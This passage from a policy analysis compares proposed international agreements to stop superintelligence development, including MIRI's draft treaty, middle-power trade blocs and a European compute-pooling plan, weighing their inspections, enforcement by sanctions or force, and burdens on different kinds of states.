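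Suppose American satellites detect unusual heat from a warehouse in Southland. The United States asks for a challenge inspection, and the Executive Council considers the evidence. If China agrees, Southland must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another party may watch the site and search anyone who leaves.

Southland has some protection. Both it and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, whom the technical body would choose from lists prepared in advance. The inspectors may share only information relevant to the agreement. However, Southland cannot vote on whether the inspection happens, and if it suspected a neighbouring country, it would have to persuade both Washington and Beijing to have that country inspected.

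Article X allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on any party's territory. This limit protects large countries far more than small ones, since 20 visits could cover every site in a country with a few data centres and a dozen suspicious buildings, but only a small sample in the United States or China. The council can change the limit by consensus, so the United States and China could agree to raise it for everyone, or conceivably for a single troublesome state.

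### A challenge inspection of a council member

If the satellites found the warehouse in China, Article X would still require consensus on the Executive Council, and no clause excludes a member from a decision about its own territory. China therefore appears able to block the inspection, as the United States could if China accused it. Scher and colleagues do not say this; it is an inference from the consensus rule.

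Asking the suspected member to stand aside would not easily fix this. With only two members, the accuser would then decide alone, which neither government would accept. A larger council could exclude the accused and still have a neutral majority.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, has the opposite default. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council's members vote to stop it, so neither the suspected state nor a single ally can block it.

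A leading state would have other ways to respond. If China refused an inspection, the United States could treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, stop approving Chinese training runs, use its own intelligence services to find out more, or threaten to withdraw. These threats could make China cooperate most of the time, because both countries would lose a lot if the agreement collapsed. Brazil or Japan could not make any of these threats as forcefully.

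The same weakness probably affects the penalties. If the council finds a violation under Article XI, it can impose extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. If that finding also needs consensus, as Article III suggests, any council member could block a finding against itself, but other parties could not.

### Who may use force, and against whom

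Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against anyone who is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement or is about to. These include sabotage by hacking, seizing chip clusters, and military strikes on AI hardware. Any party may act alone and without asking the council first, provided it has credible evidence and the action is necessary and proportionate. Except in urgent cases, the party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

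A state that attacks must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the government. If it follows these rules, the other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression, and for Southland that promise would cover attacks on its own soil.

The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can punish a party that misused force. A council member could presumably block a finding against itself here too. If China hacked an American data centre and called it a Protective Action, the two governments would have to agree on whether it was justified, and they would almost certainly disagree.

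The draft's terms expose every state equally to enforcement, but the United States and China would be very reluctant to bomb each other's data centres because each has nuclear weapons pointed at the other. Sabotage is easier to imagine. The draft's historical examples are the Stuxnet computer virus and the June 2025 air strikes, both against Iran, and the 1998 bombing campaign against Iraq. Neither country had nuclear weapons or a powerful ally willing to defend it.

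The states most at risk would therefore be those with enough chips to cause alarm but too little military strength to deter an attack. A state outside the agreement would be in more danger than a member, since inspectors could not clear it of suspicion. A state that had withdrawn would also be in more danger, because Article XV expressly leaves it open to Protective Actions. Southland might be fairly safe, because with only a few small clusters it may be too weak to threaten anyone.

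The legal basis is disputed too. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where an armed attack occurs. Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and many governments reject force against a threat that has not yet taken shape. Parties could agree to read the right more broadly, but countries that never signed would not have accepted that reading.

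Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that states would act against a danger of this size whatever a treaty said, so it may be better to write down the conditions for acting. They also argue that the threat deters best when everyone understands it in advance. Both points are reasonable if leaders believe that one superintelligence could kill everyone. A government that doubted this would see the article mainly as a licence for stronger countries to attack weaker ones.

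### What the earlier draft offered other states

The earlier draft on the book's website has almost the same training limits and chip rules, and much the same article on the use of force, but its governance is very different. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and give every party a vote in it.

| Question | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (earlier draft) | Scher and colleagues (November 2025) |
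| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sits on the council? | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| How does it approve a challenge inspection? | By majority | By consensus |
| Do all parties meet to decide policy? | Yes, at least once a year, with one vote each | No, only a review conference every three years |
| Who approves runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP? | The agency, with approval automatic after 30 days of silence unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors, with no deadline |
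| Who learns about a declared run? | Only the agency, unless it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Who must accept an amendment? | All parties | The members of the council |
| Who pays? | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's | The members of the council |

The ten elected seats would go to different regions for two years at a time. The permanent members would have no veto, so eight of the fifteen members could send inspectors to China or the United States over that country's objection. Southland might never win a seat, but it would help elect the countries that did, and it could block an amendment by itself.

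These rights would cost the other parties money. If the agency had divided its budget by the UN's scale of assessments for 2025 to 2027, under which the United States pays 22% and China about 20%, the other parties might have covered more than half of it. They would probably have thought a vote was worth that cost.

The earlier draft is harsher in a few places. It would restrict research into any kind of AI beyond machine learning, while the later draft covers only work that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification. It would also let inspectors track some researchers' whereabouts as well as their employment, a provision that Scher and colleagues dropped.

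MIRI's draft is easier for the leading states to accept. A country with 72% of the world's AI computing power would give up a lot by letting a majority of other countries decide when to search its data centres. But the changes remove the main rights that non-leading states would have received in return for accepting the same cap.

### The argument for keeping the council small

Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement could work without the United States and China, and that a council that ignored their power would fail. They also want the agreement to adapt quickly as AI changes, which is easier when fewer governments have to approve each revision. They claim to leave the final membership open, because other strong states will join only if the terms suit their interests.

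The commentary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses starting with two countries as an alternative. This would meet each side's need for verification with the smallest concessions on autonomy and transparency, and the pair could bring in others later. The broader council was meant for a world in which many governments had recognised the danger. The commentary also warns that states might not trust an agency to act independently of its most powerful members. A council of only those members would give other states more reason to worry about this.

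The argument about speed is only partly convincing. Two governments can agree faster than fifteen when they want the same thing, but either can block a decision when they don't. If the Director-General lowered the cap after an alarming discovery and China objected, the old cap would return after thirty days, whereas a majority of fifteen could have kept the new one. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in this rigidity, because it also protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it.

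MIRI's argument about power supports a veto for each leading state on changes to its own duties. It does not justify denying other states a vote, least of all on inspections or training runs in their own territory. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the nuclear powers a veto over amendments but also requires a majority of all the parties. A similar rule here would slow revisions somewhat but leave the American and Chinese vetoes intact.

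MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the parties to a defensive military coalition, of the kind that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat, and finds the usual comparison with nonproliferation treaties inadequate. The coalition comparison is preferable because non-leading states do not want to sign another treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by one of the draft's authors, the speaker describes that treaty as roughly an arrangement to let the nuclear states keep their weapons and stop the rest from getting any.

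The comparison with a coalition is partly convincing. The leaders would stop their own frontier training, so they would not be keeping a right that they denied to others. Smaller allies in wartime also often accept the command of larger ones because they expect to lose everything otherwise. If superintelligence would kill people in Southland as surely as in California, Southland would gain a great deal from any agreement that prevents it, even if Southland had no part in running the agreement.

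But a party that left this agreement would lose its chips, whereas an ally can usually leave a military coalition with its army. The agreement's inspectors would also spend most of their time checking members, while a military coalition directs most of its effort at an outside enemy. The agreement still needs nonproliferation measures. The day after the coalition post, MIRI described the plan as a nonproliferation agreement that could succeed without every country as long as members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. To states outside it, the coalition would look much like an older nonproliferation treaty.

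Non-leading states seem to have published little about this council. The nearest criticism comes from rival plans written on behalf of middle powers and European countries, which start from the claim that these states should be able to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Their proponents also warn that delay lets the leaders secure advantages that others could hardly undo. One such plan would work alongside a verification system like MIRI's Articles IV to IX, so much of the disagreement seems to be about who enforces the limits.

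That objection is strongest where the council's two members share an interest against other countries. The vetoes protect the United States and China from each other. If both wanted to reserve the next generation of AI for themselves, the amendment rule would not stop them from raising the cap, granting each other exceptions and keeping the old limits for other countries. Scher and colleagues would probably reply that neither government would want this if it understood the danger. The agreement would then depend on both governments continuing to believe in the danger for decades, through many changes of leader.

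### Building up to the agreement in stages

The two governments are not expected to accept all this at once, so Appendix C sketches six stages. Scher and colleagues describe this path as hypothetical and do not recommend it.

1. The United States and China declare principles for responsible AI at head-of-state level. They promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems, and begin to track chips.
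2. They set up secure communication channels, tell each other each year about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of very large training runs. Other countries may make disclosures of their own.
3. The two lead negotiations on the training ban, the chip rules and the research limits, and test the inspection methods on each other.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and scientists work on controlling superintelligence and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
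6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The early burdens fall almost entirely on the leading states. They would reveal the locations and capacity of their data centres and try out foreign inspections first, while Southland could watch. This order seems fair, since the leading states have the systems worth disclosing.

The United States and China would also write the rules. Scher and colleagues expect the American and Chinese methods to become templates for everyone else, with standard forms that later members fill in. By the third stage, other countries would make commitments and pay for shared research, but the two leaders would run the negotiations on limits. A state that waited until the fourth stage might find the council's membership and powers already settled.

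The second stage offers non-leading states one possible gain, shared pools of resources, so that countries could benefit from AI without paying for a complete programme of their own. The appendix doesn't specify who would fund the pools or who could draw on them, and the draft agreement contains no article that would make them permanent.

The autumn 2026 dialogue and incident channel between Washington and Beijing resemble parts of the first two stages but do not limit training. Going further would require officials who can make and check promises. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has such officials. In the United States, agencies from the National Security Agency to the Treasury share the work, and no institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or for risk-reduction talks with China. In China, responsibility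 is similarly split among ministries, security services and technical networks, and there is still no evaluator of frontier AI with clear authority. Under MIRI's draft, these two governments would have to supply the inspectors who approve every medium-sized training run in the world.

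## Plans that start with the non-leading states

The United States and China would found MIRI's coalition and run its two-member council. Other designs assume that neither government will act first, so they start with middle powers. These are countries, such as France, Japan or Brazil, that have economic or diplomatic influence but little hope of leading in AI. They would set up their own regime and then press the leading states to join.

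ControlAI and Conjecture, an AI company in London, produced a plan in 2025 that starts with the non-leading states. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls it an admirably honest account of what such a plan would take. The plan assumes that middle powers have bleak alternatives. When posting the paper online, eva b wrote that a middle power cannot win a race to superintelligence or talk a superpower out of running one. It may have to make a "Vassal's Wager", allying itself with a superpower and hoping that the superpower still respects its sovereignty after winning. The wager also fails if the superpower loses control of its AI.

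### A trade bloc against superintelligence

Members of the proposed bloc would accept the same limits they want the superpowers to accept. A separate verification system would supply the details, and the plan suggests Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft for this system. Those articles contain the training caps, the chip register and the research ban. If members copied MIRI's numbers, France's Mistral could not train a new model above 10^24 FLOP, while its American competitors still could.

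Members would also control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The import restrictions would hurt members immediately. For example, a hospital in Southland that rents a Northland model would have to find a supplier inside the bloc, probably a worse one. The plan cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents, but neither treaty made its members give up a product that so many offices use every day.

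None of this would start until the signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The plan sets this minimum so that the first countries to sign don't take on heavy burdens, or antagonise a superpower, while they are too few to have any effect.

Rich countries would find the population condition much harder to meet than the output condition. By rough 2025 figures, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada have more than a quarter of the world's output but only about 9% of its people. They would need another 900 million people, about as many as live in Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh combined. India alone would more than make up the difference, and the European Union and India together could just about meet both conditions. A populous country with no AI industry therefore has bargaining power, and could ask for help with computing or trade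 before it signs.

Once the agreement was in force, members would increase the pressure on outsiders as their research became more dangerous. They would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut all economic ties. Each step would follow a breach of a red line announced beforehand, and all members would take it together so that a superpower could not easily punish one of them alone. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right of self-defence. Scher and colleagues also allow strikes, but their coalition would include the American and Chinese armed forces.

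The plan assumes that once one superpower joins, the other's incentives will change. If China joined first, it would have to end its frontier training, but it would also add its market and factories to the embargo, and American companies would have no one left to race. China might even find this attractive, since it is behind the United States. But Japan and the European states would then be in a trade bloc with China against the United States, their main military ally, which is a lot to ask of them. If the United States joined first, it would bring Nvidia and most of the world's AI computing power, and China would have little left beyond the chips it makes itself.

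### An organisation that controls computing power

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 plan, would create a permanent institution, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), to gather most frontier computing power in a few guarded sites, beginning with existing large training centres. AI research above a compute threshold could continue only at these sites, and the threshold would fall as algorithms improved. The IOCCR would monitor everything its AI systems exchanged with the outside world. Members could use the models for approved purposes and would share the resulting technologies.

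This plan is close to MAGIC but would give members more power over the laboratory. About 30% of them, acting together, could switch off computing sites remotely. The 30% is illustrative, and the final threshold might be above half. At 30%, twelve states in an organisation of forty could shut down a data centre in Texas, whereas under MIRI's draft either leading state could probably block such a decision. A large minority could also impose a pause on AI progress that the organisation's leaders opposed. Computing time would eventually follow quotas that take account of population and need, which would favour Southland.

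Every member would formally have these powers, but some would have more power in practice. Southland would have only its vote on the off-switch, while France would also have missiles. The plan would put the data centres in remote areas so that a state could destroy one without killing many people nearby.

The plan would start with European countries, perhaps only the largest economies, or even just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Canada, Japan and South Korea might follow. France and Britain are the preferred initiators because they have nuclear weapons and less hostile relations with Washington and Beijing than those two have with each other. An early version could be a shared laboratory with open membership. The model for quick action is the European Coal and Steel Community, which France proposed in May 1950. Six countries signed the treaty eleven months later, and the Community's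 institutions were working by the summer of 1952.

The six countries that founded the European Coal and Steel Community pooled coal and steel that they already produced in large amounts. The European Union, by contrast, has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). The remote switches would work only on chips whose owners had accepted them, so until a leading state joined, the founders could switch off little besides their own machines.

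They would have to use other means against outsiders, and the plan lists escalating measures that start with market restrictions, move on to cyberattacks and sabotage, and end with missile strikes on data centres. Governments would announce these measures in advance but keep the triggers deliberately vague. One trigger might be AI that does much of the work of AI research outside a cooperative framework, and another might be too much secrecy about how a country uses its chips. The vagueness lets a government choose its response without losing credibility. It also makes compliance harder, because companies cannot know exactly what they must avoid. The trade bloc's fixed red lines seem better in this respect.

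Much of the reasoning comes from *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay arguing that states can use pressure to remove obstacles to a mutually beneficial deal rather than to extract concessions. An American president would probably still see joining as a concession, because the United States would be placing most of the world's AI computing power under an organisation whose smaller members could switch it off.

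The plan treats admitting the United States without China as risky. US membership would make it easier to pause when AI begins to automate AI research. But a bloc with a large lead might be tempted to stop admitting members and exploit that lead, and China might then develop more advanced AI on its own.

### The founders pay first

In both plans, the founders make sacrifices before the leading states give up anything. The founders would lose American AI services or pay more for substitutes, forgo models of their own, lose export sales and face retaliation. The European plan also involves more military spending. France, for example, might put nuclear missiles on land again, some on mobile launchers in other countries.

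The limits are meant to fall mainly on the United States and China, but if the pressure fails, only the founders will have restrained themselves. If the rate at which new computing capacity is added kept doubling every nine months, it would grow sixteenfold over three years of unreciprocated restraint, with nearly all the new capacity outside the bloc. Countries that joined partly to avoid permanent inferiority would be further behind than when they signed.

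The costs also differ between founders, depending on what each has to withhold.

| What founders could withhold | Who has it | Who would feel it | Cost to the founder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaking machines and their servicing | Netherlands | Chip factories, and later the AI companies they supply | ASML's sales, and possibly American parts |
| AI chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | American AI companies, fairly quickly | Major exports, and perhaps American military protection |
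| Customers | European Union, India, Japan | Companies that sell AI services | Access to the best models |
| Data-centre sites | Gulf states | American companies with buildings there | Investment, and perhaps the supply of chips |

### Whether the founders have enough leverage

Chip production looks like the founders' best source of leverage, but it would be hard to use against the United States. The Netherlands already refuses to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines, so a new embargo would add little pressure on China. To hurt American AI companies, the Netherlands would have to stop supplying Taiwan and South Korea, or persuade them to join the founders. Taiwan is an unlikely founder because it relies on American support against China. The American government could also stop exports of the light sources for the best machines, which ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, makes in San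 Diego.

An embargo would also work slowly, because the chips already in American data centres could go on training models for years. Its effect would be stronger if ASML stopped servicing machines already in use, but the factories that make AI chips also make chips for phones and cars, including those sold in the founders' countries.

*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* finds that Europe has only limited leverage in the AI value chain. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more hopeful about joint action. It argues that middle powers can together preserve some technological independence, even though none can match the United States or China alone. But independence in the sense of keeping a choice of suppliers is a much smaller aim than making a superpower stop training AI.

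PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a Project Syndicate commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. Customers could keep using any model that passed, so the founding countries would lose far less than under an import restriction aimed at whole countries. The plan would also restrict the leading states less, because a company could still train any model it liked and keep it in its own laboratory, which is where the danger would begin according to the stricter plans.

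Hosting data centres gives a government some leverage over a foreign company, but most American computing power is in the United States. Forethought relays the idea of building American data centres where other countries could easily attack them, as a guarantee that the United States would keep a bargain with its allies. Its newsletter also advises middle powers to build factories, robots and semiconductors, keep their nuclear forces able to strike back, and leave frontier AI to others. Under that strategy, middle powers accept that somebody will build superintelligence and try to secure decent treatment afterwards. A government that finds this plausible has less reason to support a coalition to prevent superintelligence.

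### Whether the United States would give way

Leicht thinks no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, because defying them would be an easy political win at home and control over domestic AI development is too strategically important to give up. He reads the ControlAI and Conjecture plan as requiring middle powers to threaten to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure.

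The plan's proponents expect to need joint sanctions, not just polite requests. They argue that sanctions would make racing more expensive, and that each new member would make it more expensive to stay outside. They concede that timing is critical, because a superpower that believed superintelligence was two to five years away might accept enormous losses for a chance at total victory. They hope that economic measures would then at least slow the American and Chinese programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent. An essay in Persuasion adds a second deadline, warning that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips may within years make superintelligence too cheap to monitor. A coalition that took a decade to gather signatures could miss both deadlines.

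Another critic objected that the United States would not have to fight the whole bloc, because it could offer one member a trade deal or threaten to withdraw US troops from that country. If the European Union and India had founded the bloc and India accepted such an offer, the Union would be left with less than 6% of the world's population. The proponents called this a good point that their first version had not addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. They also argued that leaders would be hard to bribe if they expected superintelligence to end their state's independence even if everything goes well. Such leaders probably would be hard to bribe, but there are few of them so far, and a coalition with 20% of the world's economy would need many of them to stay in office.

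The objection is stronger against the European plan, because its last resort is a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country. It argues that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response, that the United States would suffer terrible political consequences for using nuclear weapons, and that France could retaliate. The comparison with Ukraine is weak because Ukraine and Russia were already at war. The United States could also respond to a French missile with conventional forces or by abandoning Europe's defence. Britain is in a worse position than France because its Trident missiles come from a pool that the US Navy maintains.

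The plan assumes that France will hold back until AI does a substantial part of AI research. It depends on several years passing between AGI and the point at which the United States could overcome other countries' nuclear forces. If there is no broad agreement by the time AI automates research, the fallback is a frontier project led by the United States and its democratic allies, with a pause to work on safety. For a country such as France, that would be close to the Vassal's Wager.

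### What non-leading governments had done by October 2026

Twenty countries and the European Union issued a joint statement in autumn 2026 calling for measures to control frontier AI models. Norway and Finland led it, and the other signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes all the signatories as arguably middle powers, but calls the statement "just a call to action". The statement does not commit any signatory to an embargo or a cap.

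Britain did not sign, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised in his speech to the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead on a global AI agreement. A bill that the MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September goes further than this promise. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the bill would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to champion an international ban. It would therefore put the first duty on Britain, as *A Narrow Path* recommends, and Britain would still have to persuade other countries.

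ControlAI is also still trying to get the United States to move first. Miotti says the group has shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties, and he wants the United States to seek bilateral agreements with other countries once it has its own ban.

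## The drafts compared on five kinds of state

Published reviews of AI treaty proposals compare the rules more than the countries that would have to follow them. Scholefield and colleagues sort the proposals partly by how many compute thresholds they set. Some have one, above which developers take on extra duties. Others add a second, above which only an international laboratory may build models, and a few add a third, above which nobody may build them. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others propose a framework convention with similar tiers, defined by levels of risk instead of compute.

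A government would also want to know which of its own companies, chips and factories each draft would affect. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, so the table, rankings and judgements that follow are one reading of the texts.

| Draft | Cap | Inspection | Drawdown | Decision power | Benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | 10^24 FLOP for everyone except the consortium | Members check each other's enforcement, possibly inside data centres | None, except emergency shutdowns | Consortium sets the limit; votes not specified | Research results and economic gains; shares not specified |
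| Compute cap treaty | 10^24 FLOP for everyone; safeguards from 10^21 | States declare their own hardware; outside access still to be negotiated | Models above the cap go out of use; chips stay | Yearly conference; majority not specified | Good-faith promise; amount not specified |
| *A Narrow Path*, national phase | Licence from 10^25 FLOP; four bans at any size | By the state's own regulator; foreign inspection not specified | Models without a safety case, if regulators apply the rule to existing ones | Each state decides for itself | Not specified |
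| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | None until institutes judge a model too risky; audit threshold not specified | Audits during development; data-centre inspections, some at short notice | None | Network of safety institutes; voting rule not specified | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP; approval from 10^22; limits on research | Continuous, at every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Small clusters move; chips that inspectors cannot verify go off; states that leave give up hardware | United States and China, each with a veto | Supervised use of chips; other sharing not specified |
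| Middle-power trade bloc | MIRI's limits, as a suggestion | MIRI's inspections, as a suggestion | As in MIRI's draft, plus AI services from outside the bloc | Members act together | Freedom from the bloc's embargoes |
| European plan for pooled computing | A threshold that falls over time | Monitoring of all traffic in and out of the pooled systems | Frontier chips move to guarded sites | About 30% of members can switch off a site | Computing quotas that reflect population and need |

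The row for *A Narrow Path* covers only the national phase, as ControlAI's brief for lawmakers describes it. The last two plans would bind the United States and China only if they joined.

Most of the gaps are in the last two columns. None of the first five drafts gives an amount or formula for sharing benefits, and three of them have no voting rule. Votes and benefits could make up for the burdens, so a non-leading state that signed one of these drafts would know fairly well what it was giving up but not what it would get in return.

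### What a uniform cap takes from each state

Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the American company behind it could use only one five-hundredth as much for its next model. Newer models have probably used more, which would make the cut deeper. Other developers would face smaller cuts. France's Mistral, which by common estimates has passed 10^25 FLOP, could use at most a tenth as much as before, and the developer of DeepSeek-R1 could use about a quarter of what that model took.

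Southland's laboratory, whose largest run took 10^22 FLOP, would lose nothing at first. If its largest run grew 4.5 times a year, it would meet the cap after *t* years:

10^22 × 4.5^t = 10^24

t = ln 100 ÷ ln 4.5 ≈ 4.61 ÷ 1.50 ≈ 3.1 years

This assumes that growth is steady, the cap stays fixed and everyone counts operations the same way. The last assumption could easily fail. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count only the main training run or also later improvements and the compute used to run the model.

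The growth rate is also a guess. If the laboratory's runs only doubled each year, it would reach the cap in 6.6 years. It could also reach the cap in one step by renting a thousand H100s for a month.

The cap itself might fall to Southland's level. To keep permitted models from becoming more capable as algorithms improved, governments would have to lower the cap each year to a third of its previous level, on the trend that Scher and colleagues use.

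| Growth of Southland's largest run | Time to meet a fixed cap | Time to meet a cap that falls to a third each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Never | 4.2 years |
| 2 times a year | 6.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 4.5 times a year | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |

Under a falling cap, even a laboratory that never trained a larger model would reach the limit in just over four years. Such cuts are expected under Miotti's compute cap treaty. MIRI's draft restricts research on algorithms to reduce the need for them. That restriction at least protects Southland's room under the cap.

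Southland would lose nothing at first from the ban, but the lower thresholds would bring it paperwork much sooner. Its largest run is already ten times the level at which the compute cap treaty requires safeguards. That run is also exactly at MIRI's approval level, so any larger run would put the laboratory over it.

### The United States

The compute cap treaty would burden the United States most on the first day, because American companies would have to withdraw nearly all their leading models. Under MIRI's draft, they could keep selling those models but could not build larger successors.

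MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would also require the Executive Council's consensus for any transfer of machines for making AI chips, even within one country. China could therefore block new machines for a chip factory in Arizona. The US government has heavily subsidised such factories to depend less on Taiwan, and Congress might find a Chinese veto over their equipment harder to accept than a limit on AI training.

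MAGIC would end the same frontier programmes but offer a share in the laboratory that replaced them. The value of that share depends on how votes are allocated. If the United States could outvote all the other members, as under Forethought's share plan, it might regard MAGIC as a merger that it controls. With one vote per member, it would be giving an assembly control of its most valuable industry.

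The other two main drafts would place a lighter burden on the United States at the start. Under the national phase of *A Narrow Path*, American companies would need licences and would have to stop using AI to improve AI, but American officials would apply both rules. Under the conditional treaty, American companies would face audits but could otherwise continue until one of their models became too dangerous. The burden would then fall all at once, and probably on an American company first.

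The United States would lose customers and perhaps supplies for as long as it stayed out of the trade bloc. It would give up far more control by joining the European plan than by joining any of the five main drafts, because a minority of smaller states could switch off its data centres.

### China

A uniform cap would take less from China than from the United States, at least in model size. China might therefore favor the compute cap treaty, which would shut down the American models it is trying to catch up with, even though the treaty would also outlaw DeepSeek-R1 and other Chinese models that developers around the world have adopted.

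The conditional treaty may suit China even better, because it would probably stop American companies first. However, China would need a recognised institute to help judge the models.

MIRI's draft would give China, which has about a tenth of the world's computing power, half the votes on the council. On paper, no other main draft offers China such a good deal. In return, China would accept limits on chip research and an American veto over the machines it most wants to buy. A government might be more willing to accept those terms if it expected to remain behind for a decade than if it expected its own chip industry to catch up soon.

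The drafts also differ in how much they would reveal about China's smuggled chips. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would look for them, whereas the compute cap treaty relies on each government's own report until the parties agree on something stricter. Self-reporting would be easier for China to comply with, but it would also be easier for any government to cheat on.

ControlAI's licences would not apply to much of the Chinese AI industry, since several of its best-known models used less than 10^25 FLOP. MAGIC might help China argue for access to foreign chips if it complied. Both middle-power plans would put China under the same pressure as the United States, but China could gain by joining first, because the embargo would then apply to the United States.

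### A middle power with some AI industry

France is close enough to the frontier that a cap would matter, but too far behind to be offered a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China alone stopped, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. Their agreement therefore has to include countries like France, which gives those countries more bargaining power than a two-member council suggests.

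A middle power would mainly lose the chance to start a frontier AI project. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), Europe and other "bridge powers" could probably produce frontier models in the next few years by pooling the computing capacity they have, plan or could reach. Keeping up with the leaders after that would probably take much more investment. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would end such a project before it produced anything, and no draft would compensate the countries for losing an option they had not yet used.

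The *Blueprint* finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes researchers who have moved away, such as a Canadian who now works in California, so their home countries would have to persuade many of them to return. MAGIC could employ some of these researchers, whereas MIRI's draft would restrict much of their work and subject some of them to interviews by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, but their treaty articles don't set up a similar fund.

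Of the five main drafts, the conditional treaty looks best for a middle power. France and Britain have institutes in the network that would presumably judge the risk of models, and their companies could keep growing until one of their own models became too risky. This advantage would be smaller if each institute could fully test only the models made in its own country. The national phase of *A Narrow Path* would burden France more, since Mistral would need a licence for another model above 10^25 FLOP, though the licence would come from a French regulator.

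Both middle-power plans would be hardest on such a country at the beginning, when only the founders had restrained themselves.

### A state that supplies chips or chipmaking machines

The training cap is a poor measure of the burden on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. They have few very large models, but an agreement that controls hardware has to control their companies.

The compute cap treaty would barely affect chip-making states, because it restricts transfers of models, not chips. Their customers might buy fewer chips once large training runs were illegal, though people would still need chips to run smaller models. The conditional treaty would use these states' customs data but would not limit their sales. ControlAI's brief would require licences for data centres on their territory but would not regulate their chip factories.

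MAGIC and the MIRI draft would both cut off customers that stayed outside the agreement. The MIRI draft would also put monitors in chip factories. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years, weigh large vehicles as they left and sometimes X-ray them. Chip factories would be harder to check, because an inspector cannot tell what a chip does by looking at the outside of the lorry carrying it.

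Monitoring might cover people as well as goods. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments willing to pay for it could extend the monitoring of researchers to chip engineers, though they expect monitoring companies to be cheaper. They list ten hardware companies with a total of 896,000 employees, nearly half of whom (438,000) work for TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML. Most of these employees do no relevant work, and Samsung's figure presumably includes many who make phones and televisions. Even so, a rule that mentions no country could put more people under observation in South Korea than in any country with a leading AI laboratory.

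In the middle-power plans, states in the chip supply chain would do much of the enforcing. The trade bloc would depend on their refusing sales to the largest buyers, so they would lose income to put pressure on somebody else. They could ask the other founders to share that loss. None of the seven plans reserves a seat for them, although almost every AI chip depends on their factories.

### A state with no large cluster

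The cap is the least important column in the table for Southland. The compute cap treaty would hurt Southland more by banning the use of large foreign models without guaranteeing a replacement.

MIRI's draft would let Southland keep the models but require it to ask permission for its next large training run. Scher and colleagues also want monitored sites to be quick for inspectors to reach, for example within 12 hours of an airport with regular international flights. A large, poor country might have to move a university's cluster to the capital for that reason alone.

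Some uniform duties would mainly help states with expensive equipment. Under MIRI's draft, every party promises not to interfere with the satellites and other intelligence methods that parties use to check compliance. The United States and China would gain a great deal from that promise. Southland, which has no spy satellites, would make the same promise but gain little from it.

The conditional treaty would place almost no burden on Southland and bring it almost no benefit. ControlAI's brief would require it to fund a regulator even though it has few companies to regulate. MAGIC is more attractive, because a member without a laboratory could receive discoveries it could not have made itself. The European plan offers the most, since it would base computing quotas partly on population and need, but Europe must first gather the computers.

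Southland could do badly in the trade bloc, unless it had a large enough population to name a price for joining.

### How hard the drafts bind the leading states

The rankings order the five main drafts by how strictly they bind the United States and China, with 1 the strictest. They are based on each text as written, assuming both countries have joined and comply.

| Draft | Caps | Inspections | Drawdowns | Loss of control over decisions |
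| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's draft | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
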